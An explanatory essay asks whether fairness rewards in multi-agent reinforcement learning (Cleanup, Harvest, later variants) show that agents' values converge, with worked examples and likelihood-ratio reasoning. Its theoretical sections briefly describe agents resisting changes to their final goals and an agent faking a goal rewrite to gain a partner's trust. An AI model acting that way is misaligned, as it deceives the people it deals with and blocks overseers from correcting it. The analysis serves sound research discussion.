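# Designed fairness rewards as evidence that agents' values converge

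## What does it mean for agents' values to converge, and what is a fairness reward?

Artificial agents that learn by trial and error usually learn to serve themselves, and when several share a resource, they often ruin it. One remedy is to build fairness into their reward, the number that training pushes them to increase. For instance, an agent might lose points whenever it earns more than its neighbours. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) penalised unequal earnings in this way in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and their agents cooperated better than agents without the penalty.

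One might infer from such results that advanced agents in general tend toward fair values, since agents that receive a fairness reward cooperate and cooperation benefits them. People suggest this more often than they argue for it. Hughes and colleagues do not make the inference; they present their results as helping to explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist. A reader's comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, comes closer. The commenter suggests that cooperation is a convergent value for agents whose whole environment is an iterated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help or exploit each other). However, the commenter gives no argument for this and does not discuss fairness rewards.

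*Value convergence* is the claim that agents that are capable enough, or have undergone selection for long enough, end up with similar final values, whatever values they began with. A final value is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Fairness is only one of the values they might converge on.

### Possible agents and likely agents

The usual objection to value convergence is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence here as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could be very good at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach.

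The thesis may have exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. The thesis could still be true in that case, because an excellent planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts.

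Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article, presents the thesis as a claim about which agents can exist and leaves open which ones human researchers would want to build. The weak form says that an agent with any given workable goal exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal is no harder for it than the goal itself makes it. Value convergence is a claim about which agents are *likely* to arise from training, competition or self-modification. Both claims could be true, since every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible even if nearly all the agents that ever get built have similar goals.

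Pessimists and optimists can both mistake what is possible for what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes pessimists who start from the mere possibility of unfriendly AI and end up expecting almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Optimists make a similar mistake when they see one cooperative agent and conclude that intelligence tends to produce cooperative agents.

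Value convergence also differs from instrumental convergence, a second thesis of Bostrom's, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones because those are useful for almost anything. Staying in existence is one such goal. Cooperation could be another when partners are worth having, but sharing today to get more tomorrow does not mean that an agent values sharing. One of Bostrom's instrumental goals, keeping one's final goals unchanged, works against value convergence, because an agent that wants its present goals achieved has a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing them. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he can foresee the killings and objects to them now.

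### Two arguments for convergence

Bostrom lists exceptions to this rule, and one of them has become an argument for convergence. If other agents can at least partly see what an agent wants, its goals affect how they treat it, so it may achieve its present goals better by changing them.

Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips and needs a partner to help build a factory. It promises the partner half of the output. Once the factory is built, keeping the promise would leave the AI with fewer paperclips, so the AI would break it. The partner foresees this and refuses to help. If the AI can rewrite its goals so that breaking a promise is bad in itself, and can let the partner inspect the result, the partner will help build the factory, and the AI will get half of the output instead of none. Resolving to behave well would not be enough, because the partner is responding to what the AI wants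 and has no reason to trust a resolution.

Developed versions of the argument then add competition among many agents of equal technical ability, all close to the edge of survival. In this scenario, an agent that the others treat slightly better gets slightly more resources, so each gains by giving up a little more of its original goal in exchange for goals that influence its peers. Agents that don't make this trade die out. If one set of goals is best for influencing peers, the survivors end up with nearly the same goals, and little remains of what each first cared about.

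The argument is good, but only under demanding conditions. An agent far stronger than everyone else doesn't need their trust, and an agent that can fake the change will prefer to fake it. There may also be no single best set of goals. If aggression succeeds against meek agents but ruins both sides when two aggressors meet, a stable population will include both aggressive and meek agents. Some of the goals that improve an agent's bargaining position are also unkind. A visible desire for revenge deters attackers, and an agent that visibly refuses to accept less than 80 percent of any sum may get 80 percent from a partner who would otherwise get nothing. Fairness may also benefit an agent, but it would have to compete with these other goals.

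A second argument relies on selection alone and does not require agents to read one another's goals. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, lumpenspace grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, but disputes the expectation that an AI which keeps improving itself would stay bound to some trivial goal left over from training. "Paperclip" is a rough human category, lumpenspace argues, and an agent whose understanding of physics keeps changing must keep translating that category into its new terms, while also resisting changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. On this argument, rivals whose goals already involve gaining intelligence and keeping options open avoid that extra work, and over a long enough contest they win.

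In the essay, lumpenspace describes the final attractor as "neither human morality nor paperclips, but intelligence optimization itself," and does not promise that it will bring fairness or keep humans safe.

Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis never denied any of this. They accept that some goals do better than others under competition, but the thesis is about what a builder could make, so a claim about which goals win cannot refute it. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the claim about which goals are likely, which is what matters for convergence. Arbital's article already contains a more damaging reply. A clever paperclip maximiser can see that science and computing power are useful, so it will do science "for now" and lose nothing to a rival that loves science for its own sake. lumpenspace answers that selection also tests whether a set of motives holds together under reflection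 and surprise. The dispute therefore depends on how much an agent loses by translating its final goal into useful subgoals, which the essay does not measure, though it does list findings that would count against it, such as capable models that preserve their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts.

One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubted the premise that selection favours intelligence. The commenter argued that ants thrive by being closely adapted to their surroundings, and that if small agents could copy themselves using almost no resources, swarms of quick, simple agents might dominate.

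Neither argument, then, concludes that agents' values converge on *fair* values. The evidence for that would have to come from the experiments with fairness rewards, and to judge whether they can provide it, we need to know what a reward does.

### How a reward shapes an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. For example, a simulated picker might reach a fork in an orchard path, with an apple tree to the left and a bare tree to the right. At first it turns left or right at random. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and 0 for going to the bare tree. After each trip, a learning algorithm makes the choices that led to more reward more probable, and after enough trips the picker nearly always goes left. The programmer decided only which events earn a reward and how large it is, not which way the picker should turn.

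The picker's rule, "at the fork, go left", is its *policy*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, and the reward as a single number, received at each time step, that indicates how well the agent is doing. Real policies are large neural networks, and the agent usually sees only part of the state. Training improves the total reward over time, with later rewards normally counting somewhat less than immediate ones.

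When several agents pick fruit in the same orchard, they can each learn behavior that leaves them all worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five agents each choose every season whether to strip their trees or leave some fruit to seed the next crop. Each agent starts with 5 apples a season. An agent that leaves fruit gives up 4 apples but adds 2 to each of the five harvests, including its own. Each agent therefore gets 11 apples if everyone leaves fruit and only 5 if everyone strips. Yet whatever the others do, an agent gets 2 more apples by stripping.

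This is a *social dilemma*: each agent gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. Hughes and colleagues use a slightly wider definition. An agent must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than when it cooperates while others exploit it. There must also be at least one of two temptations to defect, which they call fear (when few cooperate, defecting is safer) and greed (when many cooperate, defecting brings a larger reward). The orchard has both. Their dilemmas also unfold over time, so defecting brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, which makes the damage hard to learn from.

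Now a designer adds a fairness reward. Each agent loses 0.6 points for every apple by which it out-earns another agent, averaged over the other four. The apples are the *extrinsic reward*, which the environment gives an agent for its own success. The penalty is an *intrinsic reward*, which the program computes inside the agent and adds to the extrinsic reward during learning. It is a *designed social reward* because it depends on other agents' outcomes and a person chose its form and strength.

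| Other agents who leave fruit | Reward for leaving fruit | Reward for stripping, no penalty | Reward for stripping, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 | 10.6 |

An agent that leaves fruit never earns more than the others, so it never incurs the penalty. An agent that strips while the other four leave fruit now gets 10.6, less than the 11 it would get by leaving fruit too, so training will push it toward leaving fruit. In every other row, stripping still earns more. When all five strip, nobody is ahead and the penalty is zero. This fairness reward can therefore sustain cooperation once it exists, but it gives a lone agent no reason to start cooperating.

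The word "intrinsic" can be misleading. Barto and Şimşek's *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* takes the contrast from psychology, where extrinsically motivated behaviour aims at a prize, a grade or a well-paid job, and intrinsically motivated behaviour is done for its own sake. In the orchard, "intrinsic" refers only to where the program computes the number, but the 0.6 came from outside the agent, as the apples did.

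### Fair behaviour, fair reward, fair values

The word "fair" can describe what an agent does, the reward that trained it, or what the trained agent values, and any one of these can be fair when the others are not.

An agent can behave fairly without a fairness reward. If the other pickers fine anyone who strips a tree, an agent rewarded only for its own apples will learn to leave fruit. It will look just like a considerate agent as long as the fines continue.

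A fairness reward also may not produce the behaviour its designer intended. If five agents all strip their trees and get 5 apples each, their harvests are equal, so they incur no fairness penalty even though they haven't cooperated.

Fair values are the hardest of the three to establish. An agent values fairness if it pursues fairness for its own sake, and so would keep pursuing it where it brought no further advantage. A penalty during training makes certain choices more likely. The trained agent may care about equal shares, or it may have a habit of leaving fruit in orchards that look like this one, or of avoiding whatever usually came just before a penalty. Its behavior in the training orchard would look the same in each case. For a small network that steers a figure around a grid, it is unclear whether "values" even refers to anything beyond the policy.

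The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* defines the agent's goal by the reward signal. This is a reasonable way to set up an engineering problem, but it does not settle what a trained system wants. lumpenspace's essay makes the opposite point about people, who were shaped by evolution's rewards but now use birth control. What a reward function corresponds to in natural agents, if anything, is also an open question in philosophy, and de Font-Reaulx (2026) starts from it in the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*.

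The experiments connect a fairness reward with cooperative behaviour. To infer from this that advanced agents will be fair, one must also show that the behaviour reflects the agents' values, and that the result extends to agents for which nobody wrote such a reward.

### Who or what sets the reward

The second gap depends on where a reward comes from. In the orchard, a designer who wanted cooperation added a penalty for being ahead and set its strength at 0.6. A strength of 0.4 would not have produced restraint, but a designer who tried it could then have chosen a larger number.

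Selection can also set a reward. Suppose a population starts with agents whose penalties differ, some at 0.6 and some at zero. They all learn and harvest, and the most successful are copied into the next generation with small random changes. *Fitness* is the quantity that determines which agents are copied. If fitness is the number of apples an agent collects, the penalty is not subtracted from it. An agent without the penalty that strips its trees while its four neighbours show restraint collects 13 apples to their 9, so its descendants become more common. A dislike of being ahead could survive this process only if it led an agent to collect more apples overall, for example because others treated that agent better.

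Even here, a programmer may have favoured cooperation in advance. Four restrained agents and one unrestrained agent collect 49 apples in total, while five restrained agents collect 55. If the programmer uses the whole group's harvest as fitness and copies groups instead of individuals, the programmer has again favoured cooperation, even though no agent's reward includes a fairness term.

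## What did designers build into agents that learned to be fair, and what did the agents do?

The orchard is invented, but Hughes and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind built something close to it. They took a formula that economists had written to describe people, turned it into an intrinsic reward, and used it to train groups of five agents in two small video games. Designers still use these agents as a standard of comparison.

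### The formula

People in laboratory bargaining games usually offer each other something close to an equal split, and they often reject a small offer even though rejecting it leaves them with nothing. In experimental markets, people accept very lopsided outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that one assumption could explain both findings: some people dislike unequal outcomes and will give up money to make them more equal. They wrote a player's utility, meaning how much the player likes an outcome, as

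Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is what player i earns, N is the number of players, and each Σ sums over the other players j. The α term penalizes player i for every unit by which someone else is ahead, and the β term penalizes it for every unit by which it is ahead of someone else. Dividing by N − 1 turns the totals into averages, so that inequality matters equally in small and large groups. Hughes and colleagues treat the two aversions as simple models of envy (α) and guilt (β), though these names don't imply that an agent feels anything. The orchard penalty used only the guilt term, with β = 0.6 and α = 0.

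Suppose a player earns 6 while the other four earn 10, 6, 4 and 4. With an envy weight of 0.5 and a guilt weight of 0.3, the player loses 0.5 for being 4 behind one player and a total of 0.3 for being 2 ahead of each of two others, which leaves a utility of 5.2.

The weights determine how much money a player would give up to reduce inequality. In a two-player game, someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. Someone with β = 1 would throw a dollar away to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt found that implausible, so they required β to be below 1. They also required it to be no larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to destroy 1.25 dollars of the other player's money. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences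 Estimates* (Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and reported average weights in real people of 0.467 for envy (α) and 0.331 for guilt (β).

The formula compares final payoffs, whereas in a video game rewards arrive at different moments. If two agents take turns eating apples, each is ahead on the steps when it eats and behind on the steps when the other does, although they are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

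eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

On each step t, an agent's running total eᵢ is γλ times its previous value plus whatever the agent has just earned. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ controls how quickly the total fades. The agent's reward on that step is its extrinsic reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which the program computes from everyone's running totals. The agents can observe all the totals.

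Because the totals fade gradually, even a small weight can have a large effect. If γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.9, an apple counts in full on the first step, at 89 percent of its value on the next, at 79 percent on the one after, and so on, which adds up to about 9.2 times its value. With a guilt weight of 0.05, an agent that gets one apple ahead of every other agent loses 0.05 points at once and about 0.46 points in total as its lead fades.

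### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games take place on a grid, where each agent sees a 15-by-15-square window and earns 1 point for each apple it eats. Agents can also fine each other with a beam. A successful fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, so together they lose the value of 51 apples.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, and above a certain level nothing grows. Each round starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river. An agent earns nothing while it is away cleaning, and any agent that stayed in the field can eat the apples that grow because of the cleaning.

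*Harvest* requires restraint instead of work. An apple grows back only if there are other apples nearby. On each step, an empty spot with three or more apples nearby has a 5 percent chance of growing a new one. The chance is 2 percent with two apples nearby and 0.5 percent with one. An agent that strips a patch gets its apples sooner, but nothing grows back there for the rest of the 1,000-step round.

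To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate and others to defect. In Harvest, for instance, they prevented the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. They then measured how each kind of agent's payoff changed with the number of cooperators, and the results fitted their definition of a social dilemma.

### What the agents did

Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to find good outcomes in either game. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples. The envy term did not produce this improvement.

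In Harvest the pattern was reversed. Guilt in all five agents helped slightly, while envy helped a great deal, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for overharvesting, and they learned to hold back. In a two-player version, sending a fine would take 1 point from the sender and narrow the gap by 49, so an agent with an envy weight above about 0.02 would gain by fining a player who was far enough ahead. The agents ate many more apples than selfish agents did, but they lost a huge share of the benefit to fines.

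Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents can learn from each penalty. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can quickly discover that cleaning reduces its penalty, because cleaning produces apples for the agents it is ahead of. Being fined by an envious agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the guilt penalty varies with the positions of the apples and is hard to learn from, whereas a fine arrives when an agent overharvests. They also argue that a defector's guilt penalty grows with the number of cooperators it is ahead of, so guilt, like the orchard penalty, works best where several agents already cooperate, as happens early in training in Cleanup. In Harvest, the agents learn to defect first, which gives an envious agent somebody to punish.

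When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, its benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. An immediate penalty substitutes for damage that comes too late for a selfish agent to learn from easily. The fairness term therefore helped the agents learn, as well as changing which behaviour was rewarded.

Three simpler games isolate the effect of the preferences. In each, two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button.

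In *Dictate apples*, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent can send any it has not yet eaten to the right room. In *Give apples*, the left room has twice as many apples as the right, and the left agent can add apples to the right room without giving up anything. In *Take apples*, the left room again has twice as many, and the right agent can remove the apples that the left agent has not yet collected, but does not get them.

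Selfish agents had no reason to press any of these buttons, and they didn't. Guilty agents pressed the button in Give and in Dictate, where pressing could only reduce their own supply. Envious agents pressed the button in Take, which reduced the other agent's supply without increasing their own. Hughes and colleagues compare the guilty agents to people in the dictator game, most of whom hand over between 10 and 50 percent of a sum they could keep. The comparison is limited because each agent was pressing a button that its designers had made rewarding. The formula penalises gaps between agents, which an agent can close by sharing apples or, as in Take, by destroying them.

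### What people had already decided

Before training started, Hughes and colleagues made several decisions that the agents could not change. One was to use a formula that treats equal outcomes as fair. Fehr and Schmidt had defended that choice for the laboratory, where the players are strangers, take their roles at random and have no reason to think anyone deserves more.

Hughes and colleagues also chose the weights, by training agents with many different settings and comparing the results. The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, which are about ten times the human average for envy and less than a sixth of the human average for guilt. The running totals make an exact comparison impossible, but they picked the weights that worked best in these games and did not fit them to human data.

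The designers gave every agent access to the others' rewards. An agent in Cleanup sees only part of the map, so it could not have told from its own view how well the four other agents were doing.

The designers also decided how many agents would have the term. One envious agent was enough to change Harvest, while guilt in Cleanup required most of the group. Hughes and colleagues call the mix of agents an additional hyperparameter, a setting that people fix before training, and say it must be set appropriately, particularly in games with unequal outcomes. The designers created the beam too. If its fine had taken 2 points from the target instead of 50, the envious agent would have had much less reason to police the others, and the fine would have deterred them much less.

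Hughes and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" because a selfish agent can eat while the guilty ones clean, so nearly the whole group has to be guilty. The agents also respond to what has already happened instead of what they expect to happen, which is a problem in games with a lot of chance. Hughes and colleagues also write that it "remains to be seen" whether inequity aversion would emerge if learning agents evolved, although researchers have proposed that evolution favoured fairness in humans.

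Designers have since tried to remove some of these decisions, or to find a better basis for them.

### Choosing the weights

One alternative replaces envy and guilt with altruism and fairness. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared online in July 2026, give each agent a utility that combines its own return with its partner's:

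U = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The selfishness coefficient s is the share of weight an agent gives to its own return. The fairness coefficient ρ controls how much the agent minds inequality. When ρ is 1, the utility is a weighted average of the returns, so an agent with equal weights likes returns of 9 and 1 as much as 5 and 5. When ρ is 0.5, the unequal pair has a utility of only 4. As ρ falls further, the utility approaches the smaller of the two returns.

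This design removes one limit of the 2018 agents by using the returns an agent can expect in the future instead of those it has already received. In a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents in a pair learned to clean in 9 of 10 training runs. Both learned to clean in 2 of 10 runs with the envy and guilt reward, and in none with selfish agents. A comparison in Harvest also favoured the new reward, but it used a single random seed (one set of random starting conditions).

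People still chose both coefficients with a sweep. In Cleanup they used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so each agent gave its partner's return more than twice the weight of its own. In Harvest they kept s at 0.3 and raised ρ to 0.6. When s was very small, which made the agents too altruistic, they divided both the rewards and the work much less equally. The agents also still need to know each other's rewards, and they all get the same preferences. Wei and colleagues leave it to future work to find the best coefficients automatically.

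In a simple enough game, a designer can calculate the weight. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object to rewards that maximise the group's total, because a large total can hide a great sacrifice by one member. They use *proportional fairness*, which adds up the logarithms of the agents' payoffs, so that an extra point counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. Each agent then maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus an altruism weight, a, times the logarithm of its partner's. In a two-player dilemma, mutual cooperation is stable if

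a ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

where R is the payoff when both cooperate, T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The numerator measures the temptation to defect, and the denominator measures how badly defection hurts the partner. If T is 5, R is 4 and S is 1, the altruism weight must be at least 0.16.

This calculation can replace the sweep only if the designer knows the payoffs. It finds a weight at which agents that already cooperate will continue to do so, but agents that start out defecting may keep defecting. For example, if both agents get 2 when both defect, mutual defection is also stable at an altruism weight of 0.16, because an agent that switched to cooperating alone would lower its own payoff and gain too little satisfaction from its partner's. The designer also still chooses which standard of fairness to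 use, in this case proportional fairness.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the guilt weight from human data instead. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a partner as well, and reported how happy they felt during the task. The guilt weight, 1.118, was the extra drop in happiness when a partner lost because of the participant's choice, compared with when the partner had made the choice. Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, with a penalty whenever an agent's gamble left its partner with less than the gamble's average payoff. This penalty represents guilt about causing a loss, which differs from the guilt about being ahead in the earlier formula.

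| Guilt weight | Basis for the weight | Safe choices by agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selfish agents | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | Arbitrary constant | 15.0% |
| 1 | Penalty equal to the partner's shortfall | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | Human happiness ratings | 45.9% |

People in the same situation chose the safe payment 48.4 percent of the time, so the weight from human data came closest. The evidence for that weight is weak, however. Its standard error was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, and the difference in happiness was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Mehta and Shah trained each version only once and tested no weight above 1.118. Because safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, a somewhat larger weight unrelated to human feelings might have matched people as well or better. Even a well-measured weight would determine only the size of the penalty, since the designers still chose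 its form and decided that human behaviour was the target.

### Deciding what counts as fair

Equal earnings are a reasonable standard when the agents are interchangeable. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are not. In one version of Harvest with ten agents, five earned 0.5 points per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Two agents who behaved identically would then earn very different rewards, and under a penalty on inequality, that difference would count as unfair.

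With the envy and guilt reward, the poorly paid agents fell so far behind, and received such large penalties for it, that they stopped moving, and the well-paid agents took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tested *social value orientation*, a reward that penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average earnings and its own departs from a target. This reward was meant to produce cooperation, but the poorly paid agents responded by attacking the well-paid ones in particular, using a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps. The attacks narrowed the gap in earnings, so the reward favoured them even when the well-paid agents might have been cooperating.

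The remedy is to judge each agent's outcome against the best and worst outcomes it could have had. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with two prisoners, the second of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first cooperates and the second betrays him, the first serves three years, his worst possible result, and the second serves five, his best. On a scale from each prisoner's worst outcome to his best, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. These scores show that the second exploited the first, whereas comparing only the years would make the second look like the one treated badly.

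In the games, the program rescales each agent's running total by that total's lowest and highest values so far. With this and two further changes, agents of both types cooperated more in Harvest, and the targeted attacks disappeared. In a second game, agents with unequal rewards learned to collect only coins of their own colour, as they should.

The change corrects a mistaken standard of fairness, but it requires the designer to choose a new one. Rescaling counts an agent that gets 0.5 points per apple as fairly treated as long as it does well by its own standards. Someone else might think the agents that get more per apple owe it some compensation. Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, and one of their further changes multiplies the fairness weights by a separate number for each type of agent, so that those with more influence face a stricter standard. For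 the envy and guilt reward in Harvest, they set this number at 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward ones. In the coin game it was 4 for low-reward agents, 12 for high-reward ones and 13.5 for agents with ordinary rewards. These numbers are in addition to the reward's original two weights, and Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn them during training, though theirs did not.

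The search also produced different weights for the two games. In Harvest, the envy weight was 3 and the guilt weight was 0.05. In the coin game, the envy weight was 0.05 and the guilt weight was 0.1, which breaks Fehr and Schmidt's rule that guilt should not outweigh envy.

### Doing without other agents' rewards

Demir and colleagues' remaining change limited what agents know about each other. An agent learns how another is doing when the other comes into view, or when an agent it can see passes on an earlier estimate. The agents did about as well without constant access to everyone's rewards as they did with full information, but they must still report their earnings to whoever is nearby.

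Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, go further and hide the other agents' rewards completely. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses what another agent sees and does to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. For example, an agent that has gained a point for each apple it ate can recognise that another agent has gained a point when it eats one. These estimates then go into the usual fairness formula.

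In a five-agent version of Cleanup, selfish agents collected a total of 248 points per round. Agents with the original envy and guilt reward, who could see each other's true rewards, collected 964, and agents that had to estimate each other's rewards collected 1,353. The poorest agent in the estimating group collected about 252 points, compared with 96 in the group that could see true rewards.

Agents did better with estimates of each other's rewards than with the true rewards, which seems odd, but this was probably mostly because of a forecast that was also added. An agent that has been cleaning looks poor, even though apples will soon grow for it. With a strong guilt penalty, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating entirely, apparently because any apple put them ahead of the cleaners. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent add a forecast of what it would expect to earn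 in the other's position. This roughly doubled the group's return in Cleanup.

The forecast worked only because the agents could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted them to a 15 by 15 window, the size Hughes and colleagues had used, the agents with estimated envy and guilt earned nothing in Cleanup. Their estimates of each other's rewards were as accurate as before, but the forecasts misled them. Without forecasts, these agents earned 111 points and agents that saw true rewards earned 573. Agents with a simpler preference, which values the others' gains, still did well under the restricted view, earning about 1,280 points.

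The same experiments included a harder test of the 2018 reward in Harvest, with seven agents and a newer learning algorithm. The average group return was −1,935, which is possible only if the agents fined each other heavily. The runs varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to a typical run, but the result suggests that how well envious agents police the group depends on its size, the learning method or the number of envious agents.

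Hiding the rewards still leaves most decisions to the designers. They chose the fairness formula and tuned its weights separately for each game and group size. They also decided whether the estimates should alter an agent's reward or go directly into the rule that updates its policy, and envy and guilt worked well only in the reward. During training, every agent still receives a full record of what the others see and do. The method also assumes that the same events are rewarding for everyone. When Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents, all five still ate about the same number, and those two ended up with twice the reward. Whether that is fair depends on whether fairness concerns the number of apples or their value to each agent, and the agents had no way to settle this.

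The experimenters must also decide what counts as a good result when they tune the weights. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings for the five-agent Cleanup game and picked one winner by total return and another by *Nash welfare*, a kind of average that drops sharply when any agent has very little. The winner by total return used the true rewards, and in fresh runs it produced 1,405 points for the group but only about 5 for the poorest agent. The winner by Nash welfare used estimated rewards and forecasts, and it produced 1,353 points for the group and about 252 for the poorest agent.

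## How much can a designed reward's success tell us about convergence?

Fairness rewards made agents cooperate in several games once designers had found suitable weights. This success supports value convergence only to the extent that it would have been less likely if agents' values did not converge.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence for the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence. The hypothesis here is that competition or learning would lead advanced agents to fair values without anyone writing those values in.

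A designer who takes points away from agents that out-earn their neighbours will teach them not to out-earn their neighbours, whether agents' values converge or agents take on whatever values their training happens to give them. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the reward's success is little evidence of convergence.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that values converge on fairness has odds of 1 to 4. If she expects a fairness reward to produce cooperation with probability 0.95 when values converge and 0.90 when they do not, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Learning that the reward worked multiplies her odds by this ratio, to 1.06 to 4, a probability of about 21 percent.

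An experiment could instead let the preference evolve. The agents would start without a fairness reward, random changes could make them like or dislike inequality, and the program would copy the agents that earn most. Most of them might end up disliking inequality. If she had given this result a probability of 0.70 under convergence on fairness and 0.15 otherwise, it would be about 4.7 times as likely under convergence, and her belief in convergence would rise to about 54 percent.

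| Experiment | Chance of success if values converge | Chance of success if they do not | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer writes the preference | 0.95 | 0.90 | 21% | 11% |
| Preference is free to change | 0.70 | 0.15 | 54% | 8% |

The 0.70 is below 1 because advanced agents might converge even if small agents in a simple game do not, and the 0.15 is above 0 because the game might happen to favour fairness for reasons unrelated to convergence.

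The last column shows why a designed reward's success is still some evidence for convergence. If fairness rewards had failed wherever people tried them, that would have suggested that agents cannot learn from such a preference or perform well with it, and convergence on fairness would have looked less likely. Anyone who would have counted failure against convergence must therefore count success slightly in its favour. With these numbers, she expected success with a probability of 91 percent. Success raises her probability of convergence by about one percentage point, while failure would have lowered it by about nine, and the two changes balance once each is weighted by its likelihood.

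Ten independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise her belief from 20 to about 30 percent. The evidence from the actual experiments mostly doesn't add up this way because they aren't independent. They use the same formula, or variations on it, and often the same two games. After the first success in Cleanup, another is nearly certain whether or not values converge, so its ratio is even closer to 1.

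### How tuning weakens the evidence

Searching for good weights, as Hughes and colleagues did, makes success more probable under either hypothesis, so it moves the likelihood ratio even closer to 1.

Suppose a randomly chosen pair of weights produces cooperation with probability 0.30 if values converge on fairness and 0.20 if they do not. If a designer tries one pair and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 20 percent belief in convergence to 27 percent. If a designer instead tries twenty unrelated pairs and reports the best one, the probability of at least one success is over 0.99 if values converge and just under 0.99 if they do not. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.01, so the belief stays at about 20 percent.

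It makes sense for an engineer who wants cooperative agents to search for good weights, but someone interested in convergence would learn more from the share of weights that worked than from the best result. If agents cooperated across most of the range, a process with no designer might reach workable weights by chance. If they cooperated only in a small part of the range, such a process would probably miss that part, or leave it again, unless something else held the weights there.

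### Possible preferences and selected preferences

The experiments show that a competent agent can prefer fairness. Agents with fairness rewards learned to play their games well, so a concern for other agents' earnings is not too complicated to learn from and need not make an agent incompetent. Their groups also often earned more than groups of selfish agents.

Selection also requires that some agent first acquire the preference, that the preference spread while still rare, and that it last once common. In the invented orchard from earlier, the guilt penalty fails the last two conditions. A lone agent with the penalty behaves and earns like everyone else, so selection neither favours it nor removes it. If all five agents acquire the penalty and learn restraint, a selfish newcomer out-earns them. Once one agent is stripping, the penalty is too weak to keep the other four from doing the same,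 and cooperation collapses.

Economists left the same gap for decades, explaining behaviour by people's preferences but taking the preferences themselves as given. They began to model which preferences would evolve only in the past three decades (Alger, 2022, *Evolutionarily stable preferences*).

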